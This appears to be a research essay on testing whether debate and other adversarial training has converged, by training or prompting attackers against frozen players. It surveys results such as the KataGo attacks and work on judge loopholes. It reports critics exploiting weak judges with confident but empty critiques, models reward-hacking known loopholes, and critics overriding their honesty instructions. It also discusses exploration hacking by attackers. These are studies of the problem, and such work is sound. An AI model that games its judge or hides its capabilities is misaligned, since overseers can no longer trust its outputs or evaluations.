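This is a fairly good null result. Piche and colleagues averaged it over eight seeds, and the same training method had already exploited two other models in the same game. It is still weaker evidence than a similar result in debate. Both players can earn high rewards by cooperating in this game, so an attacker can raise its reward without finding an exploit and may stop looking for one. In a zero-sum debate, it can raise its reward only by lowering the frozen player's. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs had also ended up always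 demanding everything, which makes an agent hard to exploit but doesn't make its strategy good.

The successful attacks provide little evidence about convergence, because neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GPT-5 nano had trained on this game. But they show how quickly reinforcement learning can find a weakness in a capable model.

### From "the attacker gained nothing" to "training has converged"

A developer who trains an attacker in each role and sees no gain can conclude that the players have converged only if the attackers had enough compute to learn an exploit and explored widely enough to find one. The measurement must also be precise enough to detect the gain, and the questions must include those where the weakness appears. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

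### Enough compute

In the GPT-5 nano experiment, a developer who stopped after 100 steps would have seen no exploitation and might have wrongly called the model robust.

The last two rows of the Go table show a more striking case. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. A new attacker, trained with 5% of the final player's compute, levelled off at a 4% win rate when the player searched 4,096 positions per move. An attacker with 26% of the player's compute won 59% of games at the same setting, so the earlier plateau had only looked like convergence.

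The cost of answering this objection is proportional to the number of steps. The critic in the 30-billion-parameter debate costs about $2.10 a step, so 300 steps cost $630 and five seeds of that length cost $3,150, more than eleven times the cost of the original run. A developer who retrains the players after each successful attack spends most of the compute on attacks. Over the nine rounds in Go, attacks took 18 times as much compute as defences.

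An attacker's size seems to matter less than how long it trains. The Go attackers used a network that needs about 1/48 as much compute per position as the 2022 version of KataGo, and the attacker that beat GPT-OSS-120B had 7 billion parameters.

### An argument the attacker never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the attacker samples. If the attacker produces the winning argument once in 100,000 attempts, it has a 60% chance of never producing it in a run of 51,200 games. Even if the argument appears once or twice, the update may be too small to make it common.

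Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess. Their attacker learned to beat a program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. They attribute the failures to a lack of signal, since an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. The later versions were beatable, because the program lost to the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. Further attacks gave similar results, so running extra seeds would not have revealed this.

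Attackers can also get stuck after they have learned something. In the nine rounds of Go, the players from rounds five, six and eight looked unusually robust because their own attackers did poorly. The final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three.

One remedy is to start with easier opponents. Wang and colleagues first trained against early KataGo checkpoints and moved to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once they reached the final checkpoint, they gradually increased its search. A debate developer already has earlier versions of the proposer for this. Averaging several judge votes also helps, because a critic that wins one vote out of eight still gets some reward to learn from.

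Buhl and colleagues' concern about exploration hacking also applies to the attacker. An attacker that starts from the same weights as the frozen player might avoid the arguments that would expose that player, and more compute would not necessarily prevent this.

A null result is much more convincing if the same attack succeeds against a player with a known weakness. The final checkpoint with a planted weakness is a better control than an early checkpoint, because the chess example shows that beating an early checkpoint is not enough. The developer could, for instance, prompt the proposer to concede whenever a critique mentions a particular lemma, then see whether the critic discovers this. If it doesn't, it could easily have missed a natural weakness too. The control costs about $210, the same as another attacker.

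### Gains too small or too local to see

Measuring the finished attacker is usually the cheapest part. If the true gain is zero, showing that it is below five points at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 1,240 games against each of the old and new critics. This costs about $6 for the 30-billion-parameter players and $4,600 for long agentic tasks.

An average can also hide a real gain. Suppose the new critic does 20 points better than the old one on geometry, which makes up a tenth of the questions, and two points worse on everything else. Its overall gain is only 0.2 points. But a strategy covers every question, so a critic could use the new approach on geometry and the old one elsewhere, which would gain two points. The developer can find this improvement without more training by comparing the two critics on each type of question. Picking the better critic for each type will exaggerate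 the measured gain, so the combination needs a second test on new questions.

### Questions where the weakness appears

An attacker in Go can steer the game towards positions that the frozen player handles badly. The attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues won by reaching nearly full boards, where the frozen program misjudged the result of passing. Their best guess is that the program had encountered such boards only at the very start of its training and had lost the ability to evaluate them. A critic in a debate can't choose the question, so the developer has to supply questions that expose a weakness.

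If a weakness appears on one question in 200 on average, and the run reuses the same 200 questions, there is a 37% chance that the attacker never encounters it. Drawing 64 new questions at each of 100 steps would include about 32 where it appears. New questions are easy to add because the judge can provide the reward without anyone knowing the true answers.

Even then, a weakness this rare can raise exploitability by at most half a point, which few measurements would detect. That may be acceptable if deployment resembles training. If these questions are more common or more important in deployment, convergence on the training questions is the wrong standard, and the developer has to test the rare questions separately.

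### Attacking successive checkpoints

Attacking several checkpoints in the same way shows whether a player is becoming harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) did this with Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In the three-player version, they trained an attacker for each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. The attackers earned about 1.0 per round against a very early checkpoint and about 0.25 against later ones. The maximum is 2, and equally good players would average zero.

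Solly clearly improved, but it could still be exploited, including in the two-player version. There it roughly matched expert humans, winning 48 of 100 hands, but an attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands against it.

The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 probably overstates the improvement. Each attacker trained for a million steps, while Solly trained on billions of hands, so later checkpoints may have had weaknesses that would take more than a million steps to find. Dewey and colleagues tried a larger attacker, with hidden layers four times the size, and it did no better. This makes it less likely that the attackers were too small, but doesn't show that they trained for long enough.

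Whether agents seem to become less exploitable during training can depend on the attacker. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a seven-player strategy game, and nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones. They then attacked the agents by searching over sampled moves, without training an attacker. A weak version of the attack gained less against later checkpoints. The strongest version did almost as well against later checkpoints as against earlier ones, and won up to 48% of games, where equal players would win one in seven. If they had used only the weak version, the agents would have seemed to be approaching a point where nobody could exploit them.

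### Ways to cut the cost

The savings below are for the 100-step critic that costs $210, unless the table says otherwise.

| Change | Saving | Effect on a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once new questions confirm a gain | Half, if this happens by step 50 | None, because the attack succeeded |
| Start from the current critic | Depends on how many steps it avoids | Weakens it, because the attacker inherits blind spots |
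| Train small adapters | Already included in the $210 | Probably weakens it slightly |
| Use a smaller model as attacker | At most about 70% | Weakens it |
| Use fewer questions | Almost none, with the same number of games | Weakens it |
| Use shorter questions | Roughly in proportion to length | Limits it to short questions |
| Give up at a fixed step | In proportion to the steps avoided | Weakens it, often severely |
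| Extrapolate from a short run | In proportion to the steps avoided | Useless until the attacker starts to gain |
| Train both attackers on the same games | $406 for the pair falls to about $270 | Weakens it |

An attacker's starting point affects which weakness it finds. KataGo's developer trained the program on positions from the ring attack until the original attacker's win rate fell to zero. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker with 8% of the compute used for the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. An old attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence that a new player is robust until the developer has retrained the attacker against that player.

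When Tseng and colleagues started training from a much earlier version of the attacker, the attacker found a different exploit, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Wang and colleagues also found a new weakness by starting from an early KataGo checkpoint. Starting from the current critic is a sensible way to look for small improvements with little compute, but a null result needs to be checked with at least one more attacker trained from a different start, such as the model before debate training.

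**Adapters** are the small sets of added weights that Tinker trains. Piche and colleagues used them in their successful attacks, so adapters are enough to find some exploits, though perhaps not all. Using a smaller attacker model reduces only part of the cost, because the frozen proposer still has to play. In the 30-billion-parameter debate, the proposer accounts for about $60 of the $210.

Whether it is safe to stop training depends on what triggers the stop. If the attacker has gained ten points on new questions, the developer can stop with a valid lower bound, which further training could only raise. Stopping because the attacker has not yet improved assumes that an exploit would have appeared by then, which is risky because some of the Generals.io runs started to improve late. Tseng and colleagues stopped each attack when it won most of its games or reached a compute limit, and the attackers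 that reached a limit early are the most likely to have made a player look safe.

Extrapolation works better for estimating the size of an exploit than for showing that none exists. The ring attacker won 65% of games after using 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, 94% after 7.6% and 96% after 14%. If a developer plotted the log-odds of winning against the logarithm of compute, a line through the first two points would predict a 99.6% win rate at 14% of the compute. This correctly predicts that the attacker wins nearly every game, but misses the levelling off. Part of the error arises because the attacker later trained against opponents that searched more.

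An attacker's learning curve can't be usefully extrapolated until the attacker starts to gain. The GPT-5 nano attacker's first 100 steps showed no sign of its gains after step 150. A flat curve from a short run is the same null result as before, obtained with less compute.

Normally each attacker plays its own games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead proposes recording one set of games between the current players and using it to train a best response for every role. In the 30-billion-parameter debate, this would reduce the cost of training a pair of attackers to about that of the original run. Using transcripts saved from that run would be cheaper still, since the developer would pay only for the weight updates, about $140.

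Recorded games may lack the moves that a best response would need, because the current players may never make them. A critic that learns only from recorded critiques is unlikely to discover an objection that no critic has raised. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce this problem by adding exploration when they record the games, or by occasionally training each attacker separately. In their experiments, combining recorded games with occasional separate training came close to the accuracy of fully separate training with far fewer games. A debate developer can use recorded games to look for an exploit with little compute, but a null result is credible only if the attacker has played games of its own.

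## Attackers made by prompting and by best-of-N sampling

A trained attacker costs about $210 in the debate between 30-billion-parameter players, excluding the judge. A stand-in attacker is an existing model that faces the same frozen opponent without further training. The developer either gives the model new instructions or uses best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N critiques and the developer keeps the one that does best with the judge.

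The table gives prices for attacking a frozen proposer on 400 questions, including one verdict per debate.

| Attack | Debates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One new prompt | 400 | $1.40 |
| Best of 10 | 4,000 | $14 |
| Ten rounds of prompt revision and a final test | 4,400 | $15 |
| Best of 50 | 20,000 | $70 |
| Trained critic, 100 steps | 51,200 | $256 ($210 plus $46 for verdicts) |

Best-of-N also requires new verdicts on the winning critiques, which add about 36 cents. Most of these attacks take so little compute that a developer could run them at every checkpoint. It is harder to say what their results imply about training.

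### Learning about training without training

Experiments without weight updates fall into three groups: statistics at the starting point, repeated sampling, and optimisation of the prompt or context.

Starting-point statistics come from ordinary games between the current players. They might include how closely the proposer's reward tracks correctness, or how often the judge accepts a wrong answer. They indicate what the next update is likely to reinforce, but not how the players will behave after a hundred updates.

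Elasky and colleagues used statistics of this kind to find when a prompted critic helps a weaker judge. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, raising the judge's macro-F1 (a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight) by 7 to 16 points over letting the proposer argue alone. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions before using debate to set rewards. This is sensible and takes little compute, though five pairs are too few for a general rule.

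A model's starting rate of exploitation can also be a poor predictor of how quickly exploitation becomes common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and recorded how long each model took to exploit one in at least half of its attempts. Models that exploited the loophole more often at the start sometimes took much longer. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing.

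Their own predictions therefore rely on some real training. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight new training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. The simulator only tracks behaviours that someone has already labelled, so it can't predict an unknown exploit.

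Repeated sampling runs the model on the same question many times and gives more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. Training does something similar, so repeated sampling approximates the early part of a training run. It can only show behaviour that the starting model already produces fairly often.

In prompt or context optimisation, researchers show a model the results of past games and ask it to play better or to rewrite the player's instructions. The model can reason about what the judge rewards, so it can find arguments that the player would almost never produce by default. But reading about past games differs from reinforcement learning, so the two methods may find different weaknesses.

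### How best-of-N changes a policy

Suppose a critic has written $M$ critiques of one solution, and the judge has scored them all. Rank them from 1 (least successful) to $M$ (most successful). To simulate best-of-N, draw $N$ critiques from this pool with replacement and keep the highest-ranked. The winner has rank $r$ if every draw has rank $r$ or below, but not every draw has rank $r-1$ or below, so its probability is

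$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{M}\right)^N - \left(\frac{r-1}{M}\right)^N.$$

The developer can calculate this for any $N$ without generating more text. With a pool of 50 critiques, best-of-10 picks the top one 18% of the time and almost never picks from the bottom half.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for sampling directly from a language model. The usual measure of how far best-of-N moves a model from its original policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages, over the new policy's outputs, the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original one. Many earlier papers gave its value as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound.

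| N | Chance of choosing the top critique of 50 | Effective number of critiques | Largest possible shift, in nats | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 behaviour appears in N samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 9.5 | 1.40 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 33% | 4.9 | 2.05 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2.1 | 2.93 | 0.5% |

After a shift of 1.40 nats, a chosen critique is typically about four times as likely as it was before, and after 2.93 nats, about 19 times. The bound is nearly exact when no two outputs get the same score and each output is very unlikely, as long critiques are.

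Ties make the shift smaller. If a judge outputs only yes or no, and half of a critic's attempts win, best-of-N can at most pick a winner every time, so the shift never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is. Most of the extra samples are wasted. Using the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" gives a finer score and avoids most ties.

The effective number of critiques is the number of equally weighted critiques that would give an equally precise average. It falls from 50 to about two as $N$ rises to 50, because a few critiques get nearly all the weight. Stronger selection therefore makes an estimate noisier unless the developer also enlarges the pool.

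### Behaviour too rare to sample

Best-of-$N$ multiplies the probability of any output by at most $N$. An argument that a critic produces once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in 50 samples, so even if it won every time, using it would raise a best-of-50 critic's win rate by at most half a percentage point.

Training can go much further because each update builds on the last. If each round of training had the same effect as best-of-2, two rounds would match best-of-4. Thirteen would match best-of-8,192 and raise the use of that argument from 0.01% to 56%. Real updates are smaller, but there are more of them, and what a model learns on one question can carry over to others. A run of 51,200 games would also include about five examples of the argument to learn from, provided the critic's chance of producing it doesn't fall in the meantime.

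A developer can recover some of this by looking at individual games as well as the average. Best-of-50 on 400 questions produces 20,000 critiques, which would contain about two examples of the rare argument. If one of them wins a game that every other critique loses, the developer can describe the argument in a prompt and test it on all 400 questions for $1.40. This works only if the argument is useful on many questions and someone notices it.

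### Selection can beat a player that has converged

A best-of-10 critic writes ten critiques and consults the judge before choosing one, whereas the critic trained in the game had one attempt and no access to the verdict. If finding an error takes a hard calculation that the critic gets right one time in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one success. A critic might never do that well in a single attempt, even with more training.

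A gain from best-of-N sampling may only reflect the attacker's extra attempts, so it does not by itself show that training has failed to converge. This is why the robustness measure that Tseng and colleagues use for Go limits the attacker to the same compute per move as its victim.

A new prompt avoids the problem, provided the critic's reasoning stays about as long as before. If the critic wins more games with different instructions and no extra attempts, it can reach a better policy than its current one, and the gain counts towards exploitability. For best-of-N, the developer can instead compare the gain across checkpoints. A large gain early in training that shrinks later suggests the critic has learned to produce its best arguments more reliably, though it could also mean its outputs have become less varied.

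### 52,500 calls for one question

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-n Optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, makes the most thorough use of best-of-N in debate so far. They wanted a substitute for debate training that would let them vary the pressure on each player separately.

Sampling 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique took about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these calls cost about $500 per question, or roughly one cent each, while judging with the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B cost about $3. At that price, the main set of 28 questions would cost $14,000, almost as much as training a critic for 100 steps with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

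Rebuttals account for 95% of the calls. Without them, each question would need 2,550 calls and cost about $24. Another turn with 20 samples would add a million calls and nearly $10,000 per question. But such a large tree lets the developer calculate the result for many combinations of proposer, critic and rebuttal pressure without generating anything more.

The calculation works backwards from the last turn. In the version without rebuttals, each solution's value is the average score it would receive against a best-of-N critic, and the proposer selects among solutions by that value. The invented example below has two solutions and three critiques of each. The numbers are the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

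| Solution | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Value against an ordinary critic | Value against a best-of-3 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Only critique C finds the error in the wrong solution. An ordinary critic rarely uses it, so the wrong solution looks slightly better. A best-of-3 critic uses it 70% of the time, which reverses the ranking, so the proposer prefers the correct solution. Optimising the critic improves the proposer's accuracy only when it reverses the ranking.

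The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect with learned reward models, where taking more samples can eventually lower the true reward. The effect was stronger when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data.

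Adding a prompted critic prevented the fall on the programming problems. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on Lean proofs. When the proposer instead got as many extra reasoning tokens as the debate used, accuracy was lower than with debate on programming and puzzles, but higher on Lean.

Optimising either the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. This was also true with other debaters and judges, and on 30 more questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On the programming problems, it was also true when the judge could reason before answering.

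The averages don't show how much the effect differed between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, a best-of-10 critic improved the proposer's accuracy, because stronger critiques contained a working counterexample. In one case, a wrong solution had a 59% chance of winning against an ordinary critique and no chance against a strong one. On another problem, no critique contained a counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

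Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have shown that optimising the critic is useless. With rebuttals on the programming problems, the effect looked mildly positive, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell. The intervals also widened as selection on the critic became stronger, which is expected because the effective number of critiques shrinks. Small gains are therefore hardest to detect under strong selection, where they would be most likely to occur.

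A follow-up analysis in the study's discussion suggests another reason for the null result. Extra critiques can be averaged to give each solution a more reliable score, or selected among to give a stronger opponent. Averaging had a large effect, while selection had little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Even the unoptimised critic in the main results averaged over 50 critiques, so its scores were much more reliable than a single critique's would be in a training game.

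The null result is about the proposer's accuracy, which also limits what it shows about convergence. A best-of-10 critic wins more games almost by construction, but if it lowers every solution's score by the same amount, the proposer's choice doesn't change. The critic could therefore gain a lot by changing strategy even though the proposer's accuracy stays the same.

Arcadia Alignment argues that success under best-of-N is necessary, though not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work with a given form of debate. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because training can make a useful argument common even if it almost never appears in 50 samples. Debate could therefore fail under best-of-N and still succeed in training.

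### Whether the critic has to train

If a prompted critic is enough, a developer can avoid a two-player game. The proposer trains against a fixed opponent, so there is no cycle to look for, and the developer only has to check whether the proposer has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues, however, call training the critic with the proposer "essential". In their preliminary runs, frozen critics did about the same as having no critic, or worse. The paper reports these runs in one sentence and without figures, so the evidence for this claim is thin.

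In Wells and colleagues' runs on competition mathematics, the critic trained, and the proposer's accuracy rose. But Kenton and colleagues note that the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques that were harsh and confident but had little substance, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The change was fast and severe with a small judge, and slower with a judge as capable as the debaters. The critic had the last word and was always better off if the judge rejected the solution.

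The proposer could still improve because training compared its attempts at the same question with one another. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still rate them slightly higher than wrong ones, which is enough for the proposer to learn from. These results came from one seed on a fairly easy dataset, but they show that a critic can gain reward through training without becoming a better critic.

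#### Optimisation strength

The proposers faced very different amounts of optimization pressure. Best-of-20 shifts a policy by at most 2.05 nats on each question, and the shift does not carry over to the next question. Kenton and colleagues updated every weight of their model over a long run. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its proposers may not have started to exploit a prompted critic, which is when a better critic would be most useful.

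The best direct evidence comes from a different kind of game. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code while a critic proposed tests the code might fail. An external program ran the tests, so the critic could not win by persuasion. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the code-writing model learned what the critic tended to look for. For a critic that kept training, the share stayed above 39%.

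This supports optimisation strength as an explanation, because the frozen critic was useful at first and got worse only as its opponent adapted. A best-of-N experiment starts from untrained players, so it would mainly cover the period when the frozen critic still works.

The effect on the final model was much smaller. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the model scored 92.1% after training against the frozen critic and 93.3% after training against the trained one, a difference of two problems.

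Wu and colleagues also trained models to write short biographies, with a critic that picked out facts likely to be wrong. Judged by factual precision alone, training against the frozen critic worked slightly better than training against an adapting one (82.5% compared with 81.7%). But the model achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the adapting critic and 19.6 before training.

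#### The judge and the critic

A prompted critic can help only if it notices things that the judge misses. Arcadia Alignment paired Sonnet 4.6 with a much smaller judge that answered in a single word, so the critic had plenty to add. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge reasoned at length and initially solved slightly more of the problems than the players' model did. A frozen critic of about the same ability as the judge would have had little to add, but Kenton and colleagues don't report how able their frozen critics were.

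Elasky and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They tried three pairs of models on the same programming problems. A prompted critic helped one pair by 7 to 14 points, depending on the judge's prompt, and didn't help the other two. The difference must therefore have come from the models.

The judge also determines what a critic learns from training. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, for example, critics learned to write overlong critiques. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem because a program checked each claim. Training a critic is therefore most useful when someone can verify its claims or limit its influence on the judge. When the judge is weak and neither safeguard is in place, a prompted critic may be safer.

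Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with true labels against a frozen proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The difficulty therefore lay in persuading a judge whose verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

#### The task

The task seems to matter less for this dispute. In the best-of-N experiments, the task determined whether a rebuttal helped, but optimising the critic added almost nothing in any of the three domains. On programming problems, whether the critic could compute a counterexample mattered at least as much as the differences between domains. Stronger selection helps when the critic is only just able to find the decisive objection. If the objection is easy, an ordinary critic will find it, and if the critic can't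 find it, selection favours whatever else sways the judge.

Optimisation strength probably explains most of the disagreement about whether the critic needs training. The gap in ability between critic and judge explains much of the disagreement about whether a prompted critic helps at all. A proper test would train two proposers from the same starting point with the same judge, one against a frozen critic and the other against a critic that keeps learning, and report accuracy throughout both runs. In the 30-billion-parameter debate, each pair of runs would cost about $500, excluding the cost of judging.

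If proposers learn to evade the fixed critic they train against, a frozen proposer's success against a familiar prompt or the best of ten familiar critiques is weak evidence that it is hard to beat. The stand-in attacker needs to be prompted for critiques that differ from those the proposer saw in training.

### Longer reasoning or more training

An attacker can also improve by reasoning for longer before it speaks. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains as much from 100 times more compute at inference, when it is answering questions, as from 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. By his estimate, three times more inference compute is worth about ten times more training compute.

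The estimate rests mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so the same gain in score takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord found the same slope in a training chart for o3. He also found that o3, which had roughly ten times as much training as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same performance.

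Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice when a model can solve a task at all, but advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. The original charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Epoch AI also notes that the estimate mostly leaves out best-of-N, and that including it might make inference look even better.

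If the rule applied to attackers, reasoning for ten times as long would be worth 100 times more training. For the 30-billion-parameter critic, that much training would cost $21,000, while playing 400 games at ten times the usual length would cost about $10, both excluding the judge. Ord worries about inference because developers pay for it every time someone uses the model, but an attacker needs to play only a few hundred games.

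This calculation is unreliable because the charts measure mathematical ability, not skill at finding one opponent's weaknesses, and a model can't learn a particular judge's habits by thinking longer about a problem. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that no amount of extra inference would. An attacker that reasons for longer than the original critic has the same advantage as a best-of-10 critic, so its gain may not show that training has failed to converge.

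Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a year later the $500 tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals would cost $50 to $100.

### Attackers written as code or instructions

A language model can also devise an attack and write it as a program. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach to replace the reinforcement learning step in policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly adds a best response to a list of policies. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game and either the current opponents' source code or a summary of it, then asked for a program that would beat those opponents.

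They compared three ways of writing the program. In the simplest, the model wrote it once. In the next, the model received its score and revised a losing program up to ten times. The most elaborate used AlphaEvolve, a system that maintains many versions of a program and keeps modifying the best ones.

One test by Hennes and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, where a player can gain by predicting its opponent. After 20 rounds, they played the resulting mixture of programs against 43 hand-written bots from past competitions and recorded its largest loss to any of them.

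| How the method produced each best response | Worst loss over 1,000 throws |
|---|---|
| Model writes a program once | 67 |
| Model revises the program using its score (opponents' code) | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning with a neural network | 423 |

Feedback seems to help, though the results varied a lot between the five seeds. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative than it looks, because two older learning methods lost only 9 and 16. Like a cross-play matrix, the worst loss to any of the 43 bots gives a lower bound on exploitability. It measures how robust the final mixture is, not how close each program came to a best response.

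Rock-paper-scissors suits this method because a short program can play it well, but few programs could write a convincing critique of an unfamiliar proof. In debate, the closest equivalent to such a program is a set of instructions for the critic. A model would read transcripts that the proposer won, suggest new instructions, test them on the critic and revise them. Ten rounds cost about $15. The model would have less information than Gemini did, since it would see only samples of the proposer's behaviour and could not read its strategy as code.

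An advantage of written instructions over trained weights is that people can read them. If a critic starts winning after the model instructs it to test small cases, it has probably found real mistakes, but if the new instruction was to sound more certain, the judge is probably at fault. The developer should still check some transcripts, because Kenton and colleagues found that training overrode their critic's instructions to be honest, and even an untrained model doesn't always follow its prompt.

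## Predicting from samples which judge errors training will find

Prompting and best-of-N sampling look for any argument that sways the judge. An audit instead starts from flawed responses that a judge is already known to accept, and predicts which of them a player will learn to produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, base this prediction on a quantity they call exposure. If a policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $p$ of them follow a flawed pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $f$, then

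$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f.$$

This is the expected number of responses per step that follow the pattern and are rewarded. Both factors matter because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a pattern that the policy never writes or that the judge always rejects.

The table shows two pairs of patterns that Lyu and colleagues measured before training, with 256 responses per step.

| Pair | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
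|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| First | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| Second | C | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| Second | D | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

The judge accepts B more readily than A, but the policy writes A 3.6 times as often, so A has the higher exposure (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33). In the second pair, the policy writes D more often than C, but the judge accepts C three times as often. During training, the policy exploited A before B and C before D.

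### Seeding patterns at known rates

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a frozen judge as the only source of reward. They used seven judges, which compared each answer with a reference answer. They also used 14 known patterns, all stock responses with no real attempt at the problem.

The model almost never writes these patterns on its own. To raise the rates, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. They could then test the same judge on the same patterns at different starting rates.

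Of the 36 main runs, 33 used seeded models and three were unseeded controls. Each run lasted 300 steps and produced 76,800 responses. A set of 4,000 samples, about 5% of one run's responses, measured how often a starting model wrote each pattern. Tests of each pattern on 471 problems measured how often the judge accepted it.

At the prices for the debate between 30-billion-parameter players, an audit of this size would cost under $10 for a proposer with no critic, compared with about $200 for a trained attacker. The 4,000 solutions would cost about $2 and the 6,594 verdicts at most $6.

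### The first pattern that training exploits

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in each of them the first pattern to increase rapidly had the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and ranking them by the policy's starting rate alone did so in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, each with its own starting model, are more convincing. In each run, Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

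The leading pattern in each of these six runs had at least twice the exposure of its rival, so the runs provide little evidence about cases where the two exposures are close. Lyu and colleagues considered another pair but didn't train on it, because the disagreement between exposure and the starting rate held in only 55% to 66% of resampled audits.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, it began at a step number of about 280 divided by the exposure. For pattern A, the fitted formula predicted step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than predicted but within the 90% range.

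In four other runs, a rule rejected one pattern throughout training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In two of the four, the rule blocked the pattern that had prevailed in the original run, and another pattern began to spread only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Fixing a judge's most exposed error may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if other errors are nearly as exposed.

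### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 cases were on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, no pattern took off, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), explains much of this. It compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted response has an advantage of

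$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

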